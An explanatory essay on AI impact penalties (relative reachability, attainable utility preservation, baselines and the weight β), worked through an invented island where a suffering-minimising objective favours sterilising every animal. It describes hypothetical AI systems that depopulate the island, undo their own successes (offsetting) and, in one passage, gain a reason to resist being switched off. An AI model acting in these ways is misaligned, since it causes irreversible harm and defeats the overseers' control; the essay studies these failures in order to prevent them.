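# Impact penalties that block beneficial ecological interventions as readily as harmful ones

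## Impact penalties and the depopulation problem

An impact penalty is a term in an AI system's reward, the score that training teaches the system to raise. The penalty lowers the reward more the further the system changes the world from a reference state, so the system has a reason to leave most things as they are. Researchers in AI safety proposed such penalties because designers cannot list in advance every harm a capable system might do while pursuing its goal. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, which makes it awkward to use in work meant to improve something.

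Suppose an island has lizards, seabirds, and rats that eat the seabirds' eggs and chicks, and its managers instruct an AI system to minimise the suffering of its wild animals. The system could end the suffering completely by sterilising every animal, so that none remain once the living ones die. This is depopulation, which can also take the form of removing the animals outright. A strong enough impact penalty would stop the plan, because an island without animals differs greatly from the island the system started with. But removing the rats so that the seabirds can recover is also a large change, and the same penalty may prevent that too.

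### Why minimising suffering favours an empty island

A pure suffering-minimising objective counts only animals' suffering, not their enjoyment, and rewards the system for reducing the total across the area. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the amounts of suffering in each animal's life, all zero or greater, the task reward is −(s₁ + s₂ + …), which is at most zero. An empty island gets this maximum, while an island of vaccinated, well-fed animals scores less because some of them will still fall ill or get hurt. Preventing an animal from coming into existence removes its suffering from the sum, and sterilisation can do this without necessarily hurting the animals already alive.

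The result is familiar in animal ethics. *Philosophy of a "Good Death" in Small Animals*, a paper on euthanasia in law and veterinary practice, calls the view that only bad states count "narrow hedonism". It repeats a standard criticism that if only avoiding suffering mattered, people ought to kill all animals immediately. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, describe a similar reduction to absurdity in conservation. If wild lives are very poor, nobody can feasibly improve them, and welfare outranks other environmental values, then fewer sentient wild animals would be better, and the massive loss of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years would look like good news.

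Some writers accept part of this as practical guidance. An essay on Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering, holds that reducing wild animal suffering often comes down to reducing populations of small, fast-breeding animals, and it counts parking lots and buildings among the safer ways to do so. But the essay advises restraint because habitat destruction could feed human conflicts that cause more suffering later, and could permanently turn the public against the cause. Johannsen (2022), who defends a duty to help wild animals, argues against destroying habitats to prevent births. An objective that counts only the suffering of one island's animals includes none of these writers' reasons for stopping short of depopulation, so a system that pursued it well would go ahead with depopulation.

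### Whether wild lives are on balance bad

A designer could change the objective to count enjoyment as well as suffering. Depopulation would then score well only if the average life on the island contained more suffering than enjoyment, and researchers disagree about whether wild animals' lives do.

There is a biological argument that suffering outweighs enjoyment for most wild animals. *Natural and artificial selection and suffering and well-being* points out that parents in a stable population only replace themselves on average, so if a pair produces 1,000 young, about 998 die before breeding. *Wild animal suffering and human responsibility* cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng and the philosopher Oscar Horta for the inference from these numbers to suffering. It describes a typical wild animal as one that hatches among dozens, hundreds or thousands of siblings, gets no parental care, and dies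 of hunger or predation within hours or days. Such a short life leaves little room for enjoyment to make up for a painful death. Fast-breeding species also outnumber the rest, so their lives dominate any total of suffering and enjoyment.

The count of early deaths is the solid part of this argument, but it does not settle how much a hatchling feels in its few hours of life. In 1995, Ng tried to supply the missing step with a model of how natural selection shapes feeling. He concluded that under reasonable conditions suffering exceeds enjoyment for the average wild animal, a result Zach Groff reports under the name "Buddhist Premise". Ng later withdrew his support for it. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) found an error in the model, and the corrected version leaves the balance ambiguous.

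Their worked example shows why. Feelings use biological resources, and selection divides a limited supply between making success pleasant and making failure unpleasant, so as to maximize the gap between the two. An animal that reproduces gets ln(αC + 1) units of enjoyment, where C is the amount of resources used for that feeling and α sets how much feeling each unit produces. The same formula, with its own value of C, gives the suffering of an animal that fails. If ten animals fail for each one that succeeds, α is 1, and there is 1 unit of resources per animal, the successful animal gets 2.40 units of enjoyment and the ten failures suffer 0.95 units in total. With 2 units of resources per animal, enjoyment rises to only 2.80, while total suffering rises to 5.01. The death rate is the same in both cases, so, at least in this model, early death on a large scale cannot by itself determine whether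 suffering exceeds enjoyment.

Veit (2025), in *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*, repeats his and Heather Browning's 2023 challenge to the common assumption that wild animals lead lives of terrible suffering, which they said lacks empirical support. He adds that they did not claim wild lives are wonderful either, and that the debate needs far more data. Veit also argues that good and bad feelings evolved together, because an animal needs both to weigh risks against rewards. That gives some reason to expect enjoyment wherever there is suffering, but it does not show which is greater. Veit allows that having both could help animals survive even if their lives were bad on balance. Wild Animal Initiative's *Core Concepts* also treats the question as unresolved, and as crucial for judging past interventions.

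For an objective that counts enjoyment, the answer could make depopulation a very bad plan instead of the best one, and nobody can yet give a system that answer with confidence. The dispute doesn't matter for an objective that only minimises suffering, because it ranks an empty island above one with a thousand contented lizards that each have one bad day.

### A penalty in place of a list of harms

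Forbidding sterilisation may not be enough, because the system might then cut off the food supply or keep a handful of animals under permanent sedation, and the designer would have to forbid those plans as well. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that lists of forbidden effects are fragile because deciding which parts of the world matter is a complicated question of value, and because a list can fail when a system gains the ability to affect something new. The alternative is to build a system that disturbs less of everything, in the hope that "few side effects" is simpler to teach than "no bad side effects".

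Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put the same reasoning in terms of reward. Part of a reward concerns the task, and a designer can usually write that part down. The rest concerns how the system should treat its surroundings whatever the task, and it would have to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. People have already arranged much of their environment to suit themselves, so a charge for large changes can serve as a rough substitute. In its general form:

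total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

The task reward measures progress on the assigned goal, which here is reducing suffering. The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the island on the day the system started or the island as it would be if the system had done nothing. A deviation measure expresses the difference between the actual state and the baseline as a single number. It might be based on the number of animals, on which future states remain possible (relative reachability), or on how well the system could pursue other goals (attainable utility preservation). The weight β sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward. The penalty disappears when β is 0, and the system does nothing when β is high enough.

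An early version of the formula comes from Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), a manuscript that later papers cite with the date 2017. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. One of their proposals describes the world by millions or even billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing figures, and penalizes the AI for shifting the probabilities of their values. The hope is that no AI could seize great power without disturbing some of them. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues brought the idea to a wider audience of machine-learning researchers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to Lindner and colleagues, that paper reviewed negative side effects as one of several safety problems and discussed impact penalties as a way to avoid them. Researchers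 proposed concrete deviation measures over the next few years.

Armstrong and Levinstein also wanted an upper limit on the task reward, so that no achievement could justify unlimited impact. The suffering-minimising objective already has one, since its score stops at zero. Sterilisation can at most eliminate the island's present suffering, which is finite. As long as the deviation measure registers an empty island as a change, some value of β will make the penalty outweigh that gain. An impact penalty can therefore prevent sterilisation, as the island's managers need, but the same β also prevents beneficial interventions.

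### The symmetry problem

Four kinds of intervention are at stake, all of which people carry out or propose for the good they expect from them:

- Invasive-species removal is the killing or taking away of a species that people brought to a place and that harms the wildlife or people already there. Sandler and Palmer mention ship rats and stoats in New Zealand, and grey squirrels in the UK.
- Vector suppression reduces the numbers of an animal that carries disease from one host to another, as some mosquitoes do.
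- Rewilding restores natural processes to an area, often by bringing back species that have gone missing, and leaves more of the later course to nature. *Understanding rewilding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the moving of beavers to new sites as an alternative to killing them where they conflict with farming.
- Targeted welfare measures go after a particular cause of suffering among wild animals. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, a summary of the ethics paper *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), lists fertility control, food or water in hard seasons, and treatment or vaccination against disease. Rabies vaccination has already immunised some wild populations with fairly mild ecological disruption.

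Several beneficial ecological interventions use the same means as depopulation. Removing rats from an island eliminates one species there. Fertility control can keep a population within its food supply, but it ends the population if it reaches every animal. A penalty based only on the size of a change cannot distinguish the good uses of these methods from the bad. If the deviation measure counts seabirds, a plan that leaves the island with ten more seabirds than the baseline receives the same 10β penalty as a plan that leaves it with ten fewer.

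The symmetry problem is that a penalty on the size of a change deters beneficial and harmful changes alike. A plan scores higher than doing nothing only if its gain in task reward exceeds β times its deviation. Sterilising the island changes more than removing the rats does, so it incurs a larger penalty, but under a suffering-minimising objective it also earns a larger reward. A single β can block the sterilisation and permit the rat removal only if the rat removal earns more reward per unit of change, which is not guaranteed. If more seabird chicks hatch and some of them starve, rescuing the seabirds may even score as a loss under this objective.

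Armstrong and Levinstein wrote that people want low negative impact, but nobody can define the negative impacts ahead of time. Their example is an asteroid on course for Earth. A low-impact AI assigned to aim a laser at it would refrain, because saving the planet is a very large impact. They suggest dividing the job between two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate and acts as if the other were switched off, so that neither predicts its own answer will change anything. This method depends on people knowing exactly which large effect they want, which is easier with an asteroid than with an island, where removing one species alters the prospects of the others.

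Lindner and colleagues give two cases closer to ecology. In one, a system that found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air alongside its other tasks would have a reason not to do so. In the other, a system runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. A high β shuts the plant down, and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic releases. The second case is more worrying because the penalty steers the system towards the worse option.

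Impact penalties also rely on an assumption that is less reliable in wild ecosystems. Penalizing change is a fair substitute for human values when the present state is roughly what people want, as in a tidy house. But if rats are eating the seabirds on an island, its managers want to change that state, and a penalty that uses it as the baseline protects the rats along with everything else.

An impact penalty could apply only to bad changes. Arbital objects that distinguishing acceptable changes from bad ones requires a value judgment, so this approach gives up the simplicity that made low impact attractive. The objection is especially strong in the island case, where that value judgment is the one under dispute. Someone who accepts the biological argument about early death could consider an emptied island an improvement, so an exception for beneficial interventions might allow depopulation.

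Judging how serious this problem is requires several kinds of evidence. Formal analysis shows what a penalty must do by definition, and experiments in small simulated worlds test whether systems behave as the formulas predict. Records of human interventions show how large real ecological changes were and what good or harm they did, but they are only indirect evidence of what a penalised AI system would do in the same situation.

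## How a penalty measures ecological change

An impact penalty has to express a change in the world as a number. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits this task into two choices that a designer can make separately, the baseline and the deviation measure. The system incurs the resulting penalty at every time step. On the island with the rats, some combinations of these choices penalize rescuing the seabirds more than removing every animal.

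### Two deviation measures

The simplest deviation measure assigns the maximum penalty of 1 if the system could not return the world to its baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject this measure because it ignores how much the system has destroyed. The penalty is 1 whether the system breaks one vase or a hundred. If extinction on an island is also irreversible, removing the rats would incur the same penalty as removing every animal.

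Their replacement, relative reachability, considers all the states the world could still get to:

relative reachability = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) is the reachability of x from s, which is 1 if the system could bring x about from s and 0 if it could not. A discounted version reduces this value for each step needed to reach x, so that delays count as well as permanent losses. Because of the term max(…, 0), the penalty counts states that the system has put out of reach but does not count any that it has brought within reach.

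An appendix to the paper gives an example with two vases, each either whole or broken, so there are four possible states. If both vases would have stayed whole and the system breaks one, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4. If the left vase would have broken anyway, but the system's actions leave it whole and the right one broken, the penalty is only 1/4, because only one state that would otherwise have been reachable is lost. The formula neither rewards nor penalizes saving the left vase.

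Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Their method, AUP, gives the system a set of auxiliary goals, which stand for other things it might have to do, and charges for any change in how well it could pursue them. Krakovna and colleagues write the measure as an average:

AUP = (1/n) × Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

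There are n goals, and Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the system could collect for goal i starting from state s. Turner's version adds up the differences instead of averaging them, then divides the sum by the system's total ability to achieve the goals if it does nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is a special case of the same idea, with one goal for each possible state.

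The argument for using arbitrary goals is that different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. So a system that preserves its ability to pursue many goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers intended but failed to write down.

An early post about AUP on Turner's website, TurnTrout, gives a small worked example. A system is next to a paint bucket and a closet with a one-way door, and has four auxiliary goals: a painted floor, an unpainted floor, being inside the closet and being outside it. Knocking over the bucket makes the unpainted floor impossible, so the penalty is 1/4, whether or not anyone thinks paint on the floor is bad. The penalty for entering the closet is 1/2, because the system can then neither get out nor reach the paint.

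Relative reachability and AUP also differ in how they treat gains. Let d be the baseline value minus the actual value, so that d is positive for a loss and negative for a gain. Relative reachability uses the truncated difference, max(d, 0), which penalizes only losses. AUP uses the absolute difference, |d|, which also penalizes gains, partly so that a system is penalized for abilities it gains by avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a designer can use either difference with either measure. They also acknowledge that penalizing both gains and losses can obstruct desirable change more than penalizing losses alone.

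### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the system began work. It suits environments where only the system changes anything. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with using it elsewhere through the example of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The system's only task is to reach a certain square. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so a system penalised for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. There are many opportunities for it in ecosystems, because animals eat one another and ponds dry up whether or not an AI system is present.

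The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the system receives no penalty for letting it happen. Krakovna's later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), explains that such a baseline represents what happens by default, and need not be a safe or sensible course of action. Bad outcomes that would have happened anyway do not count as the system's side effects. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but on the island it means comparing the rescue of the seabirds with a world in which they go extinct.

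The inaction baseline also gives the system a reason to undo its own successes. In another of Krakovna's test cases, the system earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the system had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the system may be penalized for it at every later step. The system then does best by taking the vase off the belt, collecting the reward and putting the vase back, which the researchers call offsetting.

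Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. Once the system has taken the vase off the belt, a safe vase becomes the new default, so breaking it would not reduce the penalty. But a comparison made one step later can miss delayed damage, because a vase the system has just placed on a moving belt is still whole. The measure therefore has to compare two simulated futures, called inaction rollouts. In one, the system takes the action and then does nothing, and in the other it does nothing from the start.

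Rollouts can give misleading results for a plan that takes several steps. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a system jumps, and the rollout includes the jump but no preparation for landing. The same problem could arise in conservation. Suppose the island's managers want to take the lizards into captivity while rat poison is on the ground and release them afterwards. If the rollout ends the system's activity after the capture, the lizards stay in cages permanently, and the penalty includes their loss from the wild.

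The stepwise baseline also discourages a system from fixing problems it has caused. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna described a system that opens the front door to go shopping. The open door then becomes part of the default, along with any wind damage or burglary that follows, so the system incurs a penalty for closing it. She said this had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline, which she had preferred. But she was not satisfied with the original inaction baseline for a long-running system, because the world in which the system never acted becomes less relevant over time. She called the choice of baseline an open question.

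Lindner and colleagues distinguish good offsetting from bad by what the system undoes. Closing the door undoes a step that was only a means to the task, while breaking the rescued vase undoes the result that made the task worth doing. On the island, collecting leftover poison would be good offsetting, and killing the recovered seabirds would be bad. In 2021 they found that existing baselines either allowed both kinds or removed the incentive for both.

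One remedy from Krakovna's group is to reward the system for every state in which the task remains done, such as every year the seabirds survive. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to protect the result might also be high enough to make the system ignore accompanying harm. The system would also have a reason to resist being switched off, since it would keep receiving rewards as long as it ran.

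According to Turner and colleagues, each baseline reflects an assumption about how the world comes to suit people's goals. The starting-state baseline implies that the initial arrangement already suits them. The inaction baseline implies that processes already under way will produce a suitable arrangement, and the stepwise baseline implies that those processes will also readjust to whatever the system does. The first two assumptions fail on the island, where the initial arrangement includes rats in the nests and the process under way is an extinction. The third also fails if nobody but the system is there to respond to the rats.

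### The island example

The island is an invented example, and its figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from any published study. It has seabirds, rats and lizards. A species that disappears cannot return, and the system can remove any species still present. The island's state is the set of species present, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. If the system does nothing, the rats wipe out the seabirds, and only rats and lizards remain from then on.

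From any state, the system can keep all its species or lose any combination of them. The inaction baseline is an island with rats and lizards, so it can reach four states: both species, rats alone, lizards alone, and no animals.

Removing the rats saves the seabirds, so seabirds and lizards remain. Four states are reachable from here too, but only two of them, lizards alone and no animals, are also reachable from the baseline. The rescue therefore makes two states with rats unreachable and two states with seabirds reachable. A one-sided measure counts only the two lost states and gives a penalty of 2/8 = 0.25. A two-sided measure also counts the two gained states and gives a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5.

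After depopulation, only the empty state is possible on the island. This removes three of the baseline's four possible states and adds none, so both measures give a penalty of 3/8 = 0.375.

The two-sided measure therefore penalizes rescuing the seabirds more than emptying the island, and changing β cannot reverse that order because β multiplies both penalties. The one-sided measure ranks the plans as most people would expect, though the gap between 0.25 and 0.375 is small for such different outcomes.

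| Plan | Species left at the end | Inaction baseline, one-sided | Inaction baseline, two-sided | Starting-state baseline, either measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | rats, lizards | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove the rats | seabirds, lizards | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fence the rats away from the nests | seabirds, rats, lizards | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Remove the rats, then the seabirds | lizards | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
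| Depopulation | none | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

The fence is a useful comparison because it harms no species. Against the inaction baseline, its one-sided penalty is zero, but its two-sided penalty is 0.5, the same as for killing the rats. Every outcome in which the seabirds survive has a two-sided penalty of 0.5, whatever method the system uses to save them, and every outcome in which they die out has a lower one.

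Offsetting also occurs on the island. Once the rats are gone, the system can lower its two-sided penalty from 0.5 to 0.25 by killing the seabirds it saved, because this brings the island closer to what would have happened anyway. The one-sided penalty stays at 0.25 whether or not the system kills them, so it neither encourages nor discourages the killing. The baseline has no seabirds, so killing them does not count as a loss.

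The starting-state baseline changes the penalties considerably. All three species are present at the start, so all eight states are reachable. No plan can add to them, so the one-sided and two-sided measures agree. Doing nothing makes the four states with seabirds unreachable, and removing the rats does the same to the four states with rats, so each receives a penalty of 0.5. Depopulation leaves only one of the eight states reachable and receives a penalty of 0.875.

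A system chooses between plans by comparing them, so the relevant figure is each plan's penalty minus the penalty for doing nothing. With the starting-state baseline, this difference is zero for rat removal and 0.375 for depopulation. The penalty therefore discourages depopulation but not rat removal, which is close to what the island's managers want.

But it does so by penalizing the system for every natural loss that it fails to prevent. The fence incurs no penalty, so the system gains 0.5β by building it instead of doing nothing. This is welcome when the seabirds are the species in danger. Suppose instead that the rats were dying out from a disease and the seabirds were recovering on their own. Doing nothing would again incur a penalty of 0.5, and the system would gain the same 0.5β by curing some rats and keeping them in a pen. On a real island with thousands of species, the sushi problem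 would extend to the whole ecosystem, because the system would have the same incentive to prevent every local extinction, whatever its cause and whether or not anyone wanted it prevented.

The stepwise baseline gives a range of figures because its rollouts cover years both before and after the seabirds die out. Let p be the share of the rollout's weight on the years before they die out. If the system removes the rats in one step, the two-sided penalty is 0.5 for any p. The penalty for depopulation in one step is (3 + 4p)/8. It is 0.375 when the seabirds are about to vanish, reaches 0.5 when p is 1/4, and approaches 0.875 when they have a long time left.

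Suppose each step is one year, and each year in the rollout counts for 1% less than the year before. The two-sided measure then penalizes the rescue more than depopulation whenever the seabirds would otherwise die out within 28 years. The sooner they would die out, the smaller the penalty for depopulation relative to the penalty for the rescue, because depopulation destroys seabirds that had less time left in the baseline. The stepwise baseline does at least remove the reward for killing the seabirds after the rescue, because by then their presence is the default and killing them adds a penalty of 0.25.

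### Counting species instead of states

These results depend on counting reachable states. AUP lets a designer count something else, and a natural choice for the island is one auxiliary goal per species. Each goal has a value of 1 if the system could still bring about a state in which that species is present, and 0 otherwise.

On the inaction baseline, the rats and the lizards score 1 and the seabirds score 0. Removing the rats raises the seabirds to 1, lowers the rats to 0 and leaves the lizards unchanged. Two of the three goals have changed, so the two-sided penalty is 2/3. Depopulation lowers both the rats and the lizards to 0, so its two-sided penalty is also 2/3 and the two plans now tie. The one-sided measure counts only losses, so the penalty is 1/3 for removing the rats and 2/3 for depopulation. Dividing by the system's total ability, as Turner's version does, would raise both two-sided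 penalties to 1, and the plans would still tie.

With a smaller set of goals, the penalty can rank the two plans in any order. If the only goal concerns lizards, removing the rats has a penalty of 0 and depopulation has a penalty of 1. If it concerns rats, both plans have a penalty of 1. If it concerns seabirds, the two-sided measure gives removing the rats a penalty of 1 and depopulation a penalty of 0, since the seabirds were going to disappear anyway. Designers who picked the seabird goal to protect the seabirds would therefore penalize only the plan that saves them.

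AUP does not need a carefully chosen set of auxiliary goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a single randomly generated goal and found that preserving the agent's ability to achieve it was enough to avoid many side effects in a simulated world. A penalty based on a random goal that depends on many features of the world should be less erratic than one based on a goal about a single species. However, the method does not guarantee that its penalty for a rescue will match people's judgment of that rescue.

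The tie between rescue and depopulation is also an accident of the island's size. Take an island with one invasive species, m species that will die out unless someone removes the invader, and k bystander species that will survive either way. There are m + k + 1 goals. Removing the invader changes m goals for the better and one for the worse, while depopulation eliminates the invader and the k bystanders. The two-sided charges are:

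- removing the invader: (m + 1)/(m + k + 1)
- depopulation: (k + 1)/(m + k + 1)

Removal receives the lower penalty only when m, the number of species it saves, is smaller than k, the number of bystanders. If it saves one species and there are twenty bystanders, its penalty is 2/22, or about 0.09, against 0.95 for depopulation. If it saves ten species and there are only four bystanders, its penalty is 11/15, or about 0.73, against 0.33 for depopulation. So a two-sided measure with species goals permits small rescues on mostly healthy islands but obstructs the largest rescues, on the islands where the invader has done the most damage.

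Reclassifying the animals can also reverse which plan gets the larger penalty, without altering anything on the island. Suppose m = 1 and k = 3. If the lizards turn out to be three separate species, the penalty is 0.4 for removing the rats and 0.8 for depopulation. If the lizards are instead one species and the seabirds are three, the penalty is 0.8 for removing the rats and 0.4 for depopulation.

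The one-sided penalty is 1/(m + k + 1) for removing the invader and (k + 1)/(m + k + 1) for depopulation. The penalty for depopulation is always k + 1 times as large, however many species are saved by removing the invader.

Counting reachable states on the same larger island gives a much worse result for the two-sided measure. There are 2^(m+k+1) possible states. The baseline island can reach 2^(k+1) of them and the rescued island can reach 2^(m+k), with 2^k in common. The losses and gains add up to a penalty of exactly 0.5 for the rescue, whatever m and k are. The penalty for depopulation is lower than that as long as there is at least one species to save. A large number of bystanders corrects this ranking when the measure counts species goals, but no number is enough when it counts reachable states.

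When there are bystander species, the one-sided count of states always penalizes depopulation more than removing the invader, but by less than a factor of two. With k bystander species, removing the invader closes off 2^k states and depopulation closes off 2^(k+1) − 1. On an island with twenty bystander species, the penalty for depopulation would be just under twice the penalty for removing the rats. Under the one-sided measure with one goal per species, it would be 21 times as large.

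A description that only lists the species on the island misses any change smaller than an extinction. Neither way of counting would penalize killing 99 out of every 100 lizards if the survivors could still breed. A designer could add population sizes, but a very detailed description causes a different problem. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are so sensitive that a small disturbance leads to a completely different state. If the description recorded where every bird nested, setting one trap might eventually change almost all of the description. The penalty would then be large for nearly any action, and a system with a high β would do nothing.

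Lindner and colleagues contrast the small changes in weather that come from moving around with causing a hurricane. Both may come from the same chaotic processes, but only the hurricane matters to people. Armstrong and Levinstein had already advised against overly detailed descriptions. Their proposal to penalize shifts in probabilities, rather than differences between two particular histories, would also average out disturbances that the system did not cause. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that did this in practice.

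In the AXRP interview, Krakovna recommended describing the world as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. By that standard, a list of the species present is too coarse if people care how many of the lizards there are, and too fine if they don't mind which of two nearly identical lizard species survives. Choosing a description therefore requires knowing what people care about.

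### Size without value

The TurnTrout post lists being "value-agnostic" among AUP's strengths, since nobody has to tell the system which effects are good. It starts from the idea that a bad impact reduces people's ability to achieve their goals, then removes the word "bad", so that impact becomes any change in that ability. AUP measures changes in the system's own abilities as a stand-in for changes in people's.

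Krakovna doubts that an impact measure can be both value-agnostic and useful. In the interview she cited Armstrong's example of a system that knocks a bucket into a swimming pool. The spill is unimportant if the bucket held ordinary water but could matter a good deal if it held something special, and telling the two cases apart requires information about people's preferences. She suggested that the measure could include this information through the description of the world, or by giving more weight to the states and goals that people value most.

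The island example supports her view. The formula for AUP contains no value judgment. But whether it ranks the rescue above, below or level with depopulation depends on which species have goals and how finely the designer divides them. The designer has no neutral way to make those choices. Even giving every species equal weight is a value judgment, because it means the last rats on the island matter as much as the last seabirds.

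Lindner and colleagues explain why measuring an effect's size more accurately would not solve the problem. How a system should treat its surroundings depends on both an effect's size and whether it is negative, neutral or positive, and a measure of size captures only the first. In their chemical plant example, the penalty would still favour the toxic reaction if the waste were weighed more precisely, because mass is the wrong quantity to measure. In their carbon-capture example, the penalty discourages a benefit even though no harm is involved.

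The island example shows both faults. The two-sided measure penalises a benefit, the survival of the seabirds, as in the carbon-capture case. It can also favour the more destructive of two plans because that plan receives a smaller penalty, as in the chemical plant case.

Early work on side effects gave a reason to use the size of a change as a guide to its harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses a system that is uncertain about its reward function and starts from the belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. That belief is sensible for accidents, such as a cleaning robot bumping into furniture. But conservationists select rat removal from a vast number of possible changes because they expect it to help seabirds, so the odds for random changes are little evidence of whether it will do harm.

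The TurnTrout post predicts that if a system's goals are already right, the penalty would make its achievements smaller but still good. This may hold for tasks that are still useful when partly done, such as vaccinating animals. But if only half of the rats are removed, the rest can breed and keep eating the chicks. A penalty that limits the project to half its size may therefore allow most of the harm to the rats without any benefit to the seabirds.

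A designer can try to build values into the measure. Both relative reachability and AUP fit a general formula from Krakovna and colleagues:

deviation = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over whatever the designer decides to count, Vₓ gives its value in each state, and wₓ is its weight. The function f is either the truncated or the absolute difference. Lindner and colleagues see this as a partial answer, since a designer can choose values and weights that reflect how much people mind each kind of effect. But the values would have to be roughly right in every state the system might bring about, and a designer could make the same mistakes in specifying them as in writing the original reward. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to do this.

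Adjusting the weights is not enough on the island if the measure remains two-sided. Suppose the designer decides the rats' presence has no value and sets their weight to zero, leaving equal goals for seabirds and lizards. Removing the rats now incurs a penalty of 1/2, entirely because the seabirds survive, and depopulation incurs the same penalty because the lizards are lost. Raising the weight on the seabirds, the species the managers most want to save, increases the penalty for rescuing them. Raising the weight on the lizards ranks the plans correctly, but only because the seabirds then count for less.

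## How heavily to penalise, and what experiments show

A plan beats doing nothing only if its task reward exceeds β times its deviation. Each plan therefore has a break-even value of β, equal to its task reward divided by its deviation, above which the system does better to stay idle.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the purpose of β with a vase and an omelette. A robot that takes the shortest path across a room breaks a vase, and a robot that makes an omelette breaks eggs. Neither change is reversible, but walking around the vase takes only a little longer, whereas the omelette can't be made without breaking eggs. A well-chosen β makes the penalty outweigh the small gain from the shortcut but not the large reward for the omelette. This works because the intended change earns far more reward per unit of deviation than the harmful one. On the island of seabirds, rats and lizards, the harmful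 plan can easily earn more per unit of deviation than the intended one.

### Two plans with the same reward

Take the inaction baseline and a measure that counts reachable states. Removing the rats then has a deviation of 0.25 if the measure is one-sided and 0.5 if it is two-sided, while depopulation has a deviation of 0.375 either way. If each plan earns a task reward of 1, the break-even weights are:

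| Plan | One-sided measure | Two-sided measure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rats | 1/0.25 = 4 | 1/0.5 = 2 |
| Depopulation | 1/0.375 = 2.67 | 1/0.375 = 2.67 |

With the one-sided measure, any β between 2.67 and 4 permits removal and blocks depopulation. At a lower β, the system would still choose removal, which has the smaller penalty, but it would depopulate the island if removal became impossible, for example because the rats avoided the poison.

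The two-sided measure has no such range. Any β high enough to block depopulation is above 2, so it also blocks removal. At any lower β the system depopulates the island, since both plans earn the same reward and depopulation has the smaller penalty.

### A reward for ending suffering

Equal rewards are a generous assumption, because a system that minimises suffering gets more reward for emptying the island. Suppose the seabirds together have a suffering score of 1, the rats 2 and the lizards 3. If the system does nothing, the rats and lizards remain and the total is 5. A plan's task reward is the amount by which it lowers that total.

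| Plan | Suffering that remains | Task reward | Break-even β, one-sided | Break-even β, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence the rats away from the nests | 6 | −1 | none | none |
| Remove the rats | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Remove the lizards | 2 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Depopulation | 0 | 5 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Below β = 13.3 the system depopulates the island, and above it the system does nothing. It never removes the rats, because depopulation scores higher whenever removal scores better than doing nothing. At β = 3, for example, removal scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 under the one-sided measure, and depopulation scores 5 − 1.125 = 3.875. The fence scores lower than doing nothing at every β because the seabirds it saves will suffer.

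The agent would choose removal at some value of β only if removal had a higher break-even weight than depopulation. With the one-sided measure, removal would have to end more than 3.33 of the 5 units of suffering, or over two thirds. With the two-sided measure, it would have to end more than 6.67 units, which is impossible because there are only 5.

A one-sided measure with one goal per species penalises depopulation more heavily relative to removal, but it doesn't help here either. The deviation is 1/3 for removal and 2/3 for depopulation, so removal breaks even at 3 and depopulation at 7.5. On an island with more bystander species, depopulation has a larger penalty, but it also ends more suffering. In general, this measure can select removal only if the invader's suffering, minus the suffering of all the species saved, exceeds the average suffering of the invader and the bystanders. Rescues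 that save the most species have the hardest time meeting this condition.

The baseline matters more than β. With the starting-state baseline, doing nothing incurs a penalty of 0.5β because the seabirds die out. The system then depopulates the island if β is below 6.9 and builds the fence if β is above 6.9. But the same baseline would also reward the system for saving the rats if they were dying out instead.

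With the inaction baseline, β has to be high enough to outweigh the most rewarding harmful plan, and it then blocks every beneficial plan that earns less per unit of deviation. The gap between the break-even values widens as the number of animals grows. If there were ten times as many lizards, with a suffering score of 30, depopulation would earn 32 and break even at β = 85.3, while removing the rats would still earn 1 and break even at β = 4 or 2.

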